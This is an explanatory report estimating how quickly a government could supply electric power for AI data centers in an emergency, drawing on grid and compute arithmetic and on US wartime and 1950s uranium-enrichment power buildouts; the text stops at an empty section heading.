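# How fast a state can mobilize electric power for AI in an emergency

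## From electric power to AI computing

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train and run their models in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that draw electricity around the clock. The largest now need about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and companies are building bigger ones. New power supply on that scale normally takes years, because developers have to secure land and permits, wait for a grid connection, order turbines and transformers, and build. A government that regarded AI as an emergency could avoid some of these delays by waiving permits, outbidding other buyers, having manufacturers fill AI projects' orders first, and diverting power from existing users. How fast could it supply the power, and how much computing would that power run?

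No state has yet mobilized electric power for AI at full scale in an emergency, so the evidence comes from wartime and Cold War programs, countries that built plants quickly during shortages, and the fastest private builders of the past two years. This evidence supports an upper bound better than it supports a forecast. The upper bound is what a state could do with known technology, ample money and political will, assuming that lawsuits, budget fights and local opposition do not stop the work. A real mobilization would probably fall short of it.

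### Capacity, energy and firm power

Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used. One gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), and a site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives the average American household's electricity use as about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so 1 GW would supply about 830,000 homes.

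*Large Load Economics* (2026), a report from the energy consultancy E3, defines capacity as the maximum power that a plant can generate under specific conditions. Engineers call the maximum under rated conditions the nameplate capacity. Few plants run at full capacity all year. A plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its nameplate capacity, and it exceeds 90% for American nuclear reactors but is about 25% for solar farms. A gigawatt of solar panels therefore produces about as much energy over a year as a steady 250 MW supply, but it produces none at night.

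Firm power is supply that a user can count on at any hour. The American think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), in its 2024 series *Compute in America*, judged solar and wind mostly unsuitable for AI data centers because the chips run day and night. Gas turbines are firmer, but they break down and need maintenance, and an AI data center's load can swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. For these reasons, a data center that generates its own power from gas has to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it needs, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 update from the International Energy Agency (IEA). A 1 GW site with no grid connection thus needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. The nameplate capacity added by a crash building program has to be adjusted down in the same way to estimate how much power will reach the chips.

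Operators size grids for the few hours of highest demand each year, so part of the equipment sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could free up 76 GW of capacity if data centers partly shut down at peak times, which would reduce their annual consumption by only 0.25%. The estimate shows that the grid lacks capacity at peak hours much more than it lacks energy. However, the engineering is hard, and data centers do not yet reduce their demand this way at scale.

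### From decision to running site

A power project for AI requires a site, permits, interconnection, equipment orders, construction, fuel and chips. Much of this work can happen in parallel, so the slowest chain of steps determines the finishing date.

The site is the easiest part for a state to secure. The land must be near a gas pipeline or a strong transmission line, and some cooling designs also need water. Private developers often spend months assembling a large parcel, while a government can offer land it already owns or compel owners to sell.

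Permitting covers air pollution from turbines, environmental review, zoning and the routes of new power lines. For a major new source of air pollution, US federal law gives the authorities a year to rule on a complete application. Transmission lines take far longer, and IFP put the delays in permitting them and in connecting new generation at ten years. These are all legal requirements, which a legislature or an executive with emergency powers can set aside, though courts may intervene.

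Interconnection is the process of joining a power plant or a large user to the grid. A grid operator studies how the newcomer would affect the network, assigns it a share of the upgrade costs and signs an agreement with it. The upgrades must then be built. In 2025, the median American power plant took well over three years to get from its request to a signed agreement, and more than five years to reach commercial operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data summarized by the American Public Power Association. Of the capacity for which developers requested interconnection between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. There are signs that waits are getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. Data centers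 wait in a separate queue for power users, which now takes up to seven years in some regions, according to *Large Load Reform* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

These medians suggest that the study and the agreement take roughly three of the five years. A state that ordered grid operators to connect its projects first and study them later could save most of that time, but it would risk destabilizing the grid. The remaining two years or so go mostly into getting transformers and switchgear and building the lines and the plant itself, which the state could not skip by waiving rules.

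On-site generation avoids the queue, but opinions differ on how much time that saves. IFP called it the most viable way to power clusters of 5 GW within five years. The IEA is more doubtful because orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and with turbines scarce, building on site may not get a large data center running sooner. These positions are partly compatible, since IFP was writing before orders surged and was concerned with permits and queues rather than turbine supply. A government with priority over turbine orders could gain the advantage IFP described, but buyers who had ordered earlier would wait longer.

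Supplying equipment is a physical step, because a priority order only changes who receives the next turbine or transformer. Making more of them requires a larger factory.

Construction is physical too, but it has turned out to be quick. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less, as the research group Epoch AI (2025) found from satellite images and public records. In its timelines Epoch AI allows 150 days between the completion of a building's roof and its first operation, for the interior, the racks and the network. Smaller sites can go up faster still. Ostrovsky gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days with gas turbines. Once the first halls are open a campus can also fill rapidly: Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus campus went from the equivalent of 92,000 H100 chips in October 2025 to 760,000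 in late May 2026. (The H100 is an NVIDIA chip from 2022 that serves as the standard unit of AI computing capacity.)

A gigawatt of gas generation burns very roughly 150 to 250 million cubic feet of gas a day, depending on the type of turbine, and a site without a pipeline of that capacity has to wait for one. A government can waive the permit, but the pipeline still has to be built.

The last step is getting the chips, and money alone does not speed this up much. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The IEA expects a shortage of memory for AI chips to continue at least through 2027. A state could reallocate existing chips, as it could reallocate power.

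### How much computing a gigawatt runs

Two formulas convert power into computing:

number of chips = site power / (overhead factor × power per chip)

training compute = number of chips × speed × utilization × time

"Power per chip" includes the chip's share of the power used by its server. An NVIDIA server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip, although the chip alone is rated at 0.7 kW. The overhead factor accounts for cooling and electrical losses in the building, and a value of 1.1 represents an efficient site. Speed is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, and utilization is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

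By the first formula, a 1 GW (one million kW) site can power 1,000,000 / (1.1 × 1.275), or about 710,000, H100s, which are 2022 chips. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilization for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the site performs about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Recent frontier models took around 10²⁶ FLOP in their final training runs, by Ostrovsky's figure, so the site could do about 25 such runs in that time, or one run 25 times as large.

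Few buyers would fill a new site with H100s today. NVIDIA's current generation, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in a single quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), so it is shipping in volume. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per chip including the rest of the site's power use. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in a less precise 8-bit format, which developers increasingly use for training.

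| Chips in a 1 GW site | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | Compute in 100 days at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 710,000 | 710,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 400,000 | 1.6 million | 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 400,000 | 3.5 million | 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

(The last row compares Rubin with the H100's own 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed.)

The same gigawatt thus does between two and ten times as much arithmetic, depending on the chip and the number format. Power that arrives two years later can run better chips. A government in a hurry that fills a site with seized older chips wastes some of the power it gave the site priority for.

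The table's figures lean optimistic. Its factor of 1.1 for cooling and losses suits average conditions, but supply has to cover the hottest afternoon. For that peak, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses default factors of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. At 1.4, a gigawatt runs about 560,000 H100s instead of 710,000. NVIDIA's figure for Rubin also assumes a site built to the company's own optimized design. As a check on the table, Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Memphis, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Applying the 1.4 factor gives about 840,000 per gigawatt of total site power. The site's chips are from the Blackwell generation, which came between the H100 and Rubin, and the result falls between the figures for those two as expected,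 though near the lower end.

A developer can get somewhat more training out of the same power by running longer or raising utilization. IFP points out that GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-3 on a cluster only six times as fast, because the run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and utilization rose from 20% to 33%. But utilization cannot pass 100%, and a run of more than about 14 months is self-defeating, since a developer who started later with better chips and software would finish first. IFP estimated that pushing both to their limits would cut the required cluster speed by a factor of 11. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that would offset 18 months of growth. After that, more training compute requires more chips or better ones, and more chips need more power.

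### Power use in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run at once, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and losses. Actual consumption is lower than this capacity figure because chips are sometimes idle and some are still in storage until a data center is ready for them.

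Worldwide AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to the November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware becomes about 40% more energy efficient each year. Together, these figures imply that power use grows roughly 1.9-fold a year (2.6 ÷ 1.4). If that rate has held since the end of 2025, the world's AI chips now need about 55 GW.

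Forecasts of energy use give lower figures, partly because they are averages. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, the research firm Gartner expects all data centers to use 565 TWh in 2026, with AI servers using 31% of that. The servers' share averages 20 GW, not counting their cooling. For the United States, Gartner puts dedicated AI data centers at 68 TWh, or just under 8 GW on average. Ostrovsky's "few percent" of American consumption implies somewhat more, perhaps 10 to 20 GW. The American total is hard to pin down, and anyone comparing estimates has to check whether they count chips sold, sites running or energy consumed.

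Single sites are easier to observe. In Epoch AI's ranking, the largest in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. It had about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, though, because its chips do more computation per watt. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

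Bengio and colleagues expect the largest single training runs to need 4 to 16 GW in 2030 if current growth continues. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, projects a similar path: 100 to 150 MW in 2025, 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and more than 4 GW in 2030. The projection is based on training compute, which has grown 4.2-fold a year. Each year, chips also become 33% to 52% more efficient and runs become 10% to 20% longer, which spreads the same work over more days, so power grows by 2.3 to 2.9 times a year. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, so a run in the upper part of the 4–16 GW range would probably have to link several sites by fiber-optic cable.

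Projections of power demand for the whole American AI sector in 2030 vary more widely. In August 2025, EPRI projected more than 50 GW. A year later, Ostrovsky extended the trend and arrived at 100 GW. The median expert in a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, which would be an average of 35 to 40 GW. The IEA projects the slowest growth, with electricity consumption by AI-focused data centers worldwide tripling between 2025 and 2030. That is about 25% a year, compared with a near-doubling each year in Epoch AI's trend.

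Forecasters differ mainly in how much they expect shortages of turbines, grid connections and chips to slow the trend. Bengio and colleagues think energy will probably not stop the growth of training runs before 2030, whereas the IEA thinks bottlenecks have already made the fastest scenarios less likely. An emergency program would target those bottlenecks. If the optimists are right, companies will have 50 to 100 GW in the United States by 2030 even without an emergency program, so the program's effect would be only the capacity it added or delivered sooner.

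## The United States in the Second World War

American utilities built new plants during the war, but they got at least half of their extra electricity by running all their plants harder. They could do so because the country's power plants stood partly idle for much of the day in 1939. Many accounts of the war economy credit construction for the added power.

### New plants and harder running

The federal government expected a wartime power shortage. Factories in the Northeast had run below capacity in 1917 and 1918 for lack of power. In March 1938, President Roosevelt ordered the Federal Power Commission, which regulated interstate electricity, and the War Department to survey the nation's supply. The two agencies predicted "widespread and critical shortages" in a war, according to *Powering the Fight* (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, 2026). They estimated that the country needed another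 1.14 GW for peacetime growth and 5 GW more for war production. The industry disagreed. Charles Kellogg, president of the utilities' trade association, said in June 1940 that power supply need not limit munitions production at all.

The generation figures in the table come from the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, minus net imports. They include power that factories generated for themselves.

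| Year | Generation, all plants (TWh) | Change on the year before | Utility capacity at year's end (GW, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 161 | +14% | 39 |
| 1940 | 180 | +12% | 40 |
| 1941 | 208 | +16% | 42 |
| 1942 | 233 | +12% | 45 |
| 1943 | 268 | +15% | 48 |
| 1944 | 281 | +5% | 49 |
| 1945 | 272 | −3% | 50 |

The capacity column is approximate. It starts from a utility fleet of about 40 GW in 1940 and adds about 2.5 GW for 1941, a figure derived from Schell's December 1942 article *The Electric Utilities and the War*. For 1942 to 1944, it adds the capacity in the article's construction schedules, minus an allowance for plants that the government deferred. It assumes another 1 GW for 1945.

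Comparing utilities' capacity with their output, excluding factories' own power plants, separates the effect of new capacity from that of running plants harder. *War Production in 1944*, the War Production Board's account of that year, gives utility output as 231 TWh, slightly more than 100 TWh above 1939. Utilities therefore generated about 130 TWh from 39 GW of capacity in 1939, a capacity factor of 38%. In 1944 they had 49 GW, and their capacity factor was 54%.

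The share of the extra 100 TWh that came from the 10 GW of new plants depends on their assumed utilization. At the 1939 rate of 3.3 TWh per gigawatt, they would have produced 33 TWh, a third of the increase. At the 1944 rate of 4.7 TWh, they would have produced 47 TWh, a little under half. The rest came from higher utilization. An error of 1 GW in the capacity estimate would change these shares by only three to five percentage points.

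The capacity factor was low in 1939 because utilities needed enough plants to cover the daily peak, when factories were still working and people had switched on their lights. War industries raised demand during the other hours. Many factories added shifts, and aluminum smelters, which use about 20,000 kilowatt-hours for each ton of metal, ran day and night. The summer lull in demand also disappeared. Utilities also had capacity above their peak load, a margin that Schell put at more than 9 GW at the end of 1941.

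The extra running eliminated the summer lull that utilities had used for maintenance, and they fell behind. In 1944 the War Production Board authorized more construction for 1945 and 1946, mainly so that utilities could take overloaded machines out of service for repair.

### Turbines, copper and steel

The War Production Board, the federal agency that directed industrial production from January 1942, decided how much a utility could build. Its main tool from 1943 was the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered steel, copper and aluminum. Each quarter a committee estimated the supply of each metal and divided it among "claimant" agencies such as the Army, the Navy and the Office of War Utilities. The agencies passed their allotments to contractors, who passed them on to suppliers. Since a mill could fill only orders that came with an allotment, the plan kept total orders close to what the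 mills could make.

In 1944, military agencies received about 55% of the carbon steel, 58% of the copper wire products and 83% of the copper from brass mills. The office responsible for civilian needs got less than 1.5% of the carbon steel.

Utilities also had to follow detailed rules about their own networks. Schell describes an order that capped a utility's stock of major materials at 60% of its December 1940 value. Utilities could make connections without the Board's approval only if the line extension was at most 250 feet and the materials cost less than $500 overhead or $1,500 underground. Most new industrial customers needed more than that, so the utility had to apply to the Board case by case. Engineers redesigned equipment to get approval. One California utility built a substation frame from poles and timber, which cut the steel from about 20,000 pounds to a few hundred. In another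 case the Board proposed replacing a copper conductor with iron pipe, but the engineers found they would need 21 four-inch pipes. They found salvaged copper tubing and persuaded the Board to allow it.

Turbines were harder to replace. The companies that built steam turbines for power plants also built them for ships, and both kinds needed heavy forgings, steel castings and stainless steel blades. Schell reported that utilities planned to add 3.1 GW in 1941 but fell 0.6 GW short, partly because of other demands on the turbine makers. The ship program then grew, and in 1944 manufacturers delivered 1,636 ship turbines with a combined 18 million horsepower (about 13.4 GW), more than all the capacity that utilities had added in the previous five years.

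Ship turbines were not direct substitutes for power station turbines. Most were small, averaging about 8 MW, and many drove propellers through gears without a generator. Even so, the comparison suggests that the country could have built power plants considerably faster if it had given them priority over ships. Planners allowed generating capacity to grow only after meeting other needs, so its wartime growth is a poor guide to how fast American industry could have built power plants.

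The Board sometimes took equipment that a utility already had. Kroneberg (1945) describes how the Treasury requisitioned two 42.5 MW turbine generators from a working plant in Long Beach, California, in late 1942. The government shipped them to an allied country that had lost a large power station, because new machines would have taken too long. To replace the Long Beach units, the Board found an 80 MW machine that a manufacturer had just started building for a Midwestern utility whose expansion the authorities had canceled. Engineers adapted it to the lower steam pressure at Long Beach and assembled much of the auxiliary equipment from leftover and secondhand parts. Removing the old units and getting steam into the new one took about ten months. Reallocation thus supplied both the ally and Long Beach within a year, but the Midwestern utility did not get its machine.

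### Pooling, war time and civilian use

Before the war, many utilities ran their own plants for their own customers and had limited connections to their neighbors. Expanding those connections freed capacity. Neighboring systems reached peak demand at different hours, so one could use a plant that another did not need at the time. They could also share spare units instead of each keeping its own. Regions with plenty of water could send hydropower to places that would otherwise burn oil.

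In December 1941, days after Congress declared war, 11 utilities in the south-central states agreed to pool their power for an aluminum plant in Arkansas. The plant needed 120 MW, but the whole state had only 100 MW of capacity. Emanuel and colleagues report that the utilities expected new transmission lines between their systems to free up another 200 MW from existing plants. In 1942, a pool in the Northwest joined 150 plants with a combined capacity of 3.3 GW. In May of that year, the War Production Board made such cooperation compulsory for every utility.

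According to Kroneberg's figures, war industries and military camps added about 1 GW of demand in Arizona, California and Nevada. Utilities had scheduled plants to meet it, but officials from the Board asked them to defer 715 MW and run the whole area as one system instead. The utilities added only about 550 MW after the new demand arrived. Between 1939 and 1944, sales of electricity nearly doubled while generating capacity grew by 25%.

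Engineers also got more capacity from the wires and transformers. Fans could raise a transformer's capacity by 25% to 33%. Southern California Edison, a private utility, moved about 100,000 kilovolt-amperes of transformers (roughly enough for a 100 MW load) from lightly loaded places to overloaded ones. It also assembled spares from different substations to serve new war plants without delay. Customers had to accept less steady voltage in return.

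"War time" also helped. From February 1942 to September 1945 the whole country kept its clocks an hour ahead year-round. On winter afternoons, more factories and offices had closed before people turned on their lights at home, so the two loads overlapped less. The War Production Board estimated in 1944 that a return to standard time would require about 1 GW of new capacity, or 2% of the utility fleet. Kroneberg estimated that war time cut peak demand in his region by about 10% but saved only some 250 MW of plant there, closer to 5% of the region's capacity. These estimates come from engineers who supported the measure, and nobody could check them by comparing the same winter with and without war time.

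Cuts to household use freed little electricity for the war. The government asked people to save electricity, and coastal cities dimmed their lights, partly to hide ships from submarines. But residential use rose every year and was 62% higher in 1944 than in 1939, according to the Census Bureau. Commercial use rose by 44%. The restrictions mainly limited new demand, because households could not buy many appliances and utilities were short of meters and small transformers for new connections. Even so, rural electrification continued, and about 125,000 farms got power in 1944.

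War industry itself freed more power. Electricity use by the primary metals industry, which includes aluminum and steel, fell from 45 TWh in 1943 to 37 TWh in 1945, partly because the Board cut aluminum production once it had enough. That left an average of almost 0.9 GW for other users.

Julius Krug, who ran the Board's power program, said in a wartime speech that he knew of no war plant that had started late for lack of electricity. He was praising his own program, but CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base* similarly concludes that federal intervention kept energy shortages from stalling production. Emanuel and colleagues add that voltage drops and fuel shortages did disrupt some factories and smelters, which coped by staggering their shifts. The industry therefore had a great deal of unused capacity, as Kellogg claimed, but separate utilities could not bring it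 to the war plants on their own, as the government claimed.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority's dams

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933, carried out the best-known building program of the war. It already owned a chain of dams in the Southeast and had the designers, crews and machinery to build more. Carter and Chambers count one TVA dam completed in 1941 and three in each of the next three years (*Dams and hydroelectric power plants owned by the federal government*).

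Douglas Dam in eastern Tennessee was built the fastest. Senator Kenneth McKellar had opposed it because the reservoir would flood good farmland, but Congress approved it within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor. TVA began construction in February 1942, closed the gates in February 1943 and started the first generator in March. Crews worked around the clock. TVA had just finished Cherokee Dam, which took about 16 months from August 1940, and it reused much of Cherokee's design, equipment and workforce at Douglas.

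Fontana Dam in western North Carolina took three times as long to build as Douglas under the same emergency authority, which shows how much the site matters. Fontana is 480 feet high and stands in what was then a remote gorge, and TVA had to build a town for the workers. Construction began in January 1942. The reservoir started to fill in November 1944, and the first generator ran in January 1945, only seven months before Japan surrendered.

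The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) increased its total capacity from 1,493 MW in November 1942 to 2,507 MW in August 1945, according to figures that the historian of physics Cameron Reed obtained from TVA. The increase of about 1 GW includes steam units and extra generators at older dams. Capacity grew by roughly 370 MW, or 21%, a year, several times the national rate. TVA was a single owner that could choose its sites, and it had begun much of this work before Pearl Harbor.

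### Power for the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb, needed electricity mainly to separate uranium-235 from the more common uranium-238. The separation plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the two largest users of electricity were Y-12, which used electromagnets to bend the paths of uranium ions, and K-25, which pumped uranium gas through porous barriers. The project has also become a template for AI policy, with advocates calling for *A Second Manhattan Project for AI*.

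General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, approved the site in the fall of 1942. Its location near Norris Dam gave it river water and access to TVA's network. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Oak Ridge, TN*, work there had begun before Roosevelt formally authorized the project on December 28. Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, similarly drew power from the Northwest's federal dams.

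The project did not depend entirely on TVA. K-25 had to run without interruption, so the Army built a coal-fired plant of about 238 MW beside it. Construction began in the middle of 1943, and the first generator was producing power by the following spring. Groves could get equipment ahead of almost anyone else. In September 1942 he had obtained authority to use the AAA priority rating, which outranked all others, when a lower rating would not get an order filled. Utilities, by contrast, had an AA-5 rating for ordinary maintenance. (The Defense Production Act gives a president comparable power over orders today.)

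Even a high priority rating could not easily secure enough copper. Y-12's magnets needed thousands of tons of it, and Groves recalled in his memoir that demand from defense projects far exceeded the national supply (excerpted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded*, 2025). The Army instead borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury and had manufacturers make it into magnet windings and heavy conductors. Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, and the Army returned nearly all of it after the war. The loan removed an obstacle to using the power at Oak Ridge but did not increase the power supply.

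At full operation, Oak Ridge consumed about 0.9 percent of the electricity generated in the United States. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Manhattan Project's district engineer, wrote in 1987 that it consumed one-seventh, which is too high by a factor of about 16. The National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* repeats his figure.

Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, compared Nichols's claim that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of national output with the surviving records. Oak Ridge's highest sustained use came in August 1945, when it consumed about 200 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 269 MW over the month's 744 hours. The country generated about 22.7 billion kilowatt-hours in an average month between 1943 and 1945, so Oak Ridge's share was 0.9%. One-seventh of national output would have been more than 4 GW, well above TVA's capacity. Reed suspects that Nichols had TVA in mind, since the 310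 MW that Oak Ridge's transmission equipment could deliver was about one-eighth of TVA's capacity.

The Census Bureau's series supports the correction, putting nuclear energy's electricity use in 1945 at 3.1 TWh, or 1.1% of the national total. That implies an average of 354 MW, which is more than Reed's peak for Oak Ridge, but the series covers the whole nuclear program, including Hanford. The two sources may not reconcile exactly, but both put the share near 1%. The enrichment plants of the 1950s needed far more electricity.

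### How fast supply grew

American utilities expanded their capacity by about 5% a year between the end of 1939 and the end of 1944. In the fastest years, 1942 and 1943, they added close to 3 GW a year, or between 6% and 7%. National generation grew more than twice as fast, by almost 12% a year from 1939 to 1944. Average output was nearly 14 GW higher in 1944 than in 1939, and 4 GW of that increase came in 1943.

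Oak Ridge shows how fast the state could supply power to one favored user. Reed's records show Y-12 drawing power from November 1943, a little over a year after Groves approved the site, and the complex reached its peak less than three years after approval. Electricity supply does not seem to have delayed the complex. By mid-1945 the transmission equipment could deliver about 40 MW more than the complex ever used for a sustained period, while the separation plants took years to design, build and repair. A user whose machines were ready sooner could therefore probably have received 269 MW sooner.

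That is only about a quarter of the computing load at the largest AI site of November 2026, but it was a substantial share of national supply. A user taking 0.9% of American electricity in 2030 would draw between 4 and 5 GW, which is within the range that Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to need that year.

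## Power for uranium enrichment, 1950–1956

Between 1950 and 1957, the United States raised its atomic weapons program's share of national electricity use to more than 6%, about seven times the share of wartime Oak Ridge. It feared falling behind a rival, and the electricity powered machines that ran day and night. This makes the program the closest precedent for an emergency effort to power AI.

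The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began in June 1950. American Heritage attributes some of the urgency of those years to a sense that the United States had not stockpiled enough bomb material. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb program from the Army, enlarged the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge and began a second at Paducah, Kentucky. In July 1952, Congress authorized a further expansion, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1952) put its cost at $3.4 billion. The expansion included plutonium reactors, more additions at Oak Ridge and Paducah, and a third enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. The AEC expected it to increase planned output of uranium-235 by 150%.

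### Why enrichment needed constant power

All three plants used gaseous diffusion, as the wartime K-25 plant had. Compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas against a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter than those containing uranium-238 (349 atomic mass units versus 352), so they move slightly faster and pass through the pores more often. At best, one stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by √(352/349), or 1.0043. Enriching natural uranium from 0.7% to 90% uranium-235 multiplies that ratio by about 1,240. Even with perfect stages, this would take roughly 1,660 of them (ln 1,240 / ln 1.0043), and real plants needed thousands.

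The gas loses pressure at every barrier, so an electric motor must drive a compressor at each stage. Nearly all the electricity the motors use ends up as heat. The Department of Energy's *Historic American Engineering Record for Selected Processing and Support Facilities* (2022) describes cooling towers at Portsmouth that evaporated 20 million gallons of water a day. If the motors stop, the gas along the chain starts to mix again, and the plant has to redo the lost enrichment. Operators therefore wanted the same power at every hour of the year. AI data centers also need power at every hour, though their load is less steady.

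### Four dedicated power plants

The AEC chose its sites partly for their power supply. According to Barton's *Atomic Energy and the Ohio River*, the AEC's criteria for Paducah included fuel and water for large new power plants and a substantial supply of electricity while crews built them. To save time, the AEC considered only land the government already owned at least in part.

In the fall of 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission asked the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) for 1,000 MW for its uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. A few months later it assigned half of that supply to Electric Energy, Inc., a company owned by five private utilities. TVA and Electric Energy built their power plants on opposite banks of the Ohio River, at Shawnee in Kentucky and Joppa in Illinois respectively. TVA received authorization for its first four units on January 6, 1951, and started the first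 on April 9, 1953, according to the National Park Service's *National Register of Historic Places Registration Form* (2016). It received approval for six more in July 1952. Joppa has six 184 MW units and began operating in 1953, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Electric Energy Invests Millions to Upgrade Illinois Power Plant* (2008).

The Portsmouth project moved faster from plan to power contract. According to the PORTS Virtual Museum's chronology, the AEC announced the expansion in April 1952, President Truman signed the funding bill on July 15, and the AEC named the site on August 12. Private utilities in the region formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) on October 1 and signed a power contract with the AEC two weeks later. Crews broke ground for the enrichment plant on November 18. OVEC built two power stations, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana, which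 the company describes as the largest that private industry had ever built.

| Power plant | Enrichment plant | Builder | Units | Capacity (MW) | Units started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shawnee | Paducah | TVA | 10 | 1,350 | April 1953 to October 1956 |
| Joppa | Paducah | Electric Energy, Inc. | 6 | 1,104 (2008 rating) | From 1953 |
| Kyger Creek | Portsmouth | OVEC | 5 | 1,086 | From 1955 |
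| Clifty Creek | Portsmouth | OVEC | 6 | 1,304 | 1955 to 1956 |

The four plants had a combined capacity of about 4.8 GW. Oak Ridge drew on TVA's general network, which grew at the same time. TVA (2008) lists nine units at its Kingston plant, near Oak Ridge, with 1,456 MW of capacity and construction dates of 1951 to 1955.

OVEC also had to build transmission lines, and its contract called for the main ones to be ready between August 1954 and August 1955. They ran at a nominal 330,000 volts, which equaled the American record, and each circuit could carry 1,000 MW over 50 to 75 miles. The company's network now has 705 circuit miles of such lines.

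### A contract that moved the risk to the government

Power plants last for decades, so a utility that builds 2 GW solely for a weapons program could be left with plants that nobody needs if a treaty or a change of policy shrinks the program. The AEC took on most of that risk in its contract with OVEC (*Exhibit 10.6*, 1952, with amendments up to 1993).

The AEC agreed to buy power from OVEC for 25 years. It paid an energy charge for the electricity it used and a demand charge, based on OVEC's costs, for the capacity it reserved. If the government canceled, it had to pay cancellation costs, which in the amended text of the agreement include continued demand charges. OVEC could therefore expect to recover its investment even if the enrichment plant closed.

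The guarantee also made the project easy to finance. The owners put in only $20 million, and OVEC raised the rest by selling $360 million in mortgage bonds at 3¾% and $60 million in notes at 4%, according to Time. The owners supplied less than 5% of the money, and the lenders relied mainly on the government's promise to pay.

Other terms helped with the schedule. The AEC promised to use its best efforts to get OVEC and its sponsoring utilities priority for equipment. Until OVEC's own units were ready, the sponsors had to supply up to 465 MW from their existing systems. They also provided backup power when a unit broke down and took whatever power the AEC did not need.

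The AEC expected its demand at Portsmouth to rise from 27 MW in July 1954 to 382 MW in January 1955, 1,174 MW in December 1955 and 1,800 MW in November 1956. OVEC had little capacity of its own during the first part of that increase, so its sponsors' existing plants supplied power that let the enrichment plant start earlier. Builders started up each group of enrichment stages as they finished it, so OVEC did not need all eleven generators ready at once.

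OVEC planned eleven generators of 200 MW each, and the other two builders also each repeated a single size of unit. Engineers could reuse drawings, manufacturers could make parts in series, and crews could move from one unit to the next. TVA saved more design work by basing Shawnee on two of its earlier plants, but its designers still had so much other work that TVA hired outside firms to draw up the construction plans.

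OVEC's contract scheduled Clifty Creek's fifth unit for commercial operation in February 1956 and the sixth for that June. Five units were running there by the end of 1955, according to the company's history, so at least one started early.

Tax law also encouraged defense construction. Under a 1950 act, a company with a government certificate could write off the certified part of a new plant over five years, much faster than usual. This mattered most to companies that had to recover their investment through market sales. It probably did less to speed up OVEC than the power contract, which already covered OVEC's costs.

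Such a guarantee costs the state little at first but leaves it with a large liability. In early 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission's commissioners were preparing to buy the rest of OVEC's output. Their minutes record that they removed a passage about cancellation charges from a letter to the congressional committee that oversaw them, and offered the committee a copy of the contract instead.

### Late equipment, strikes and costs

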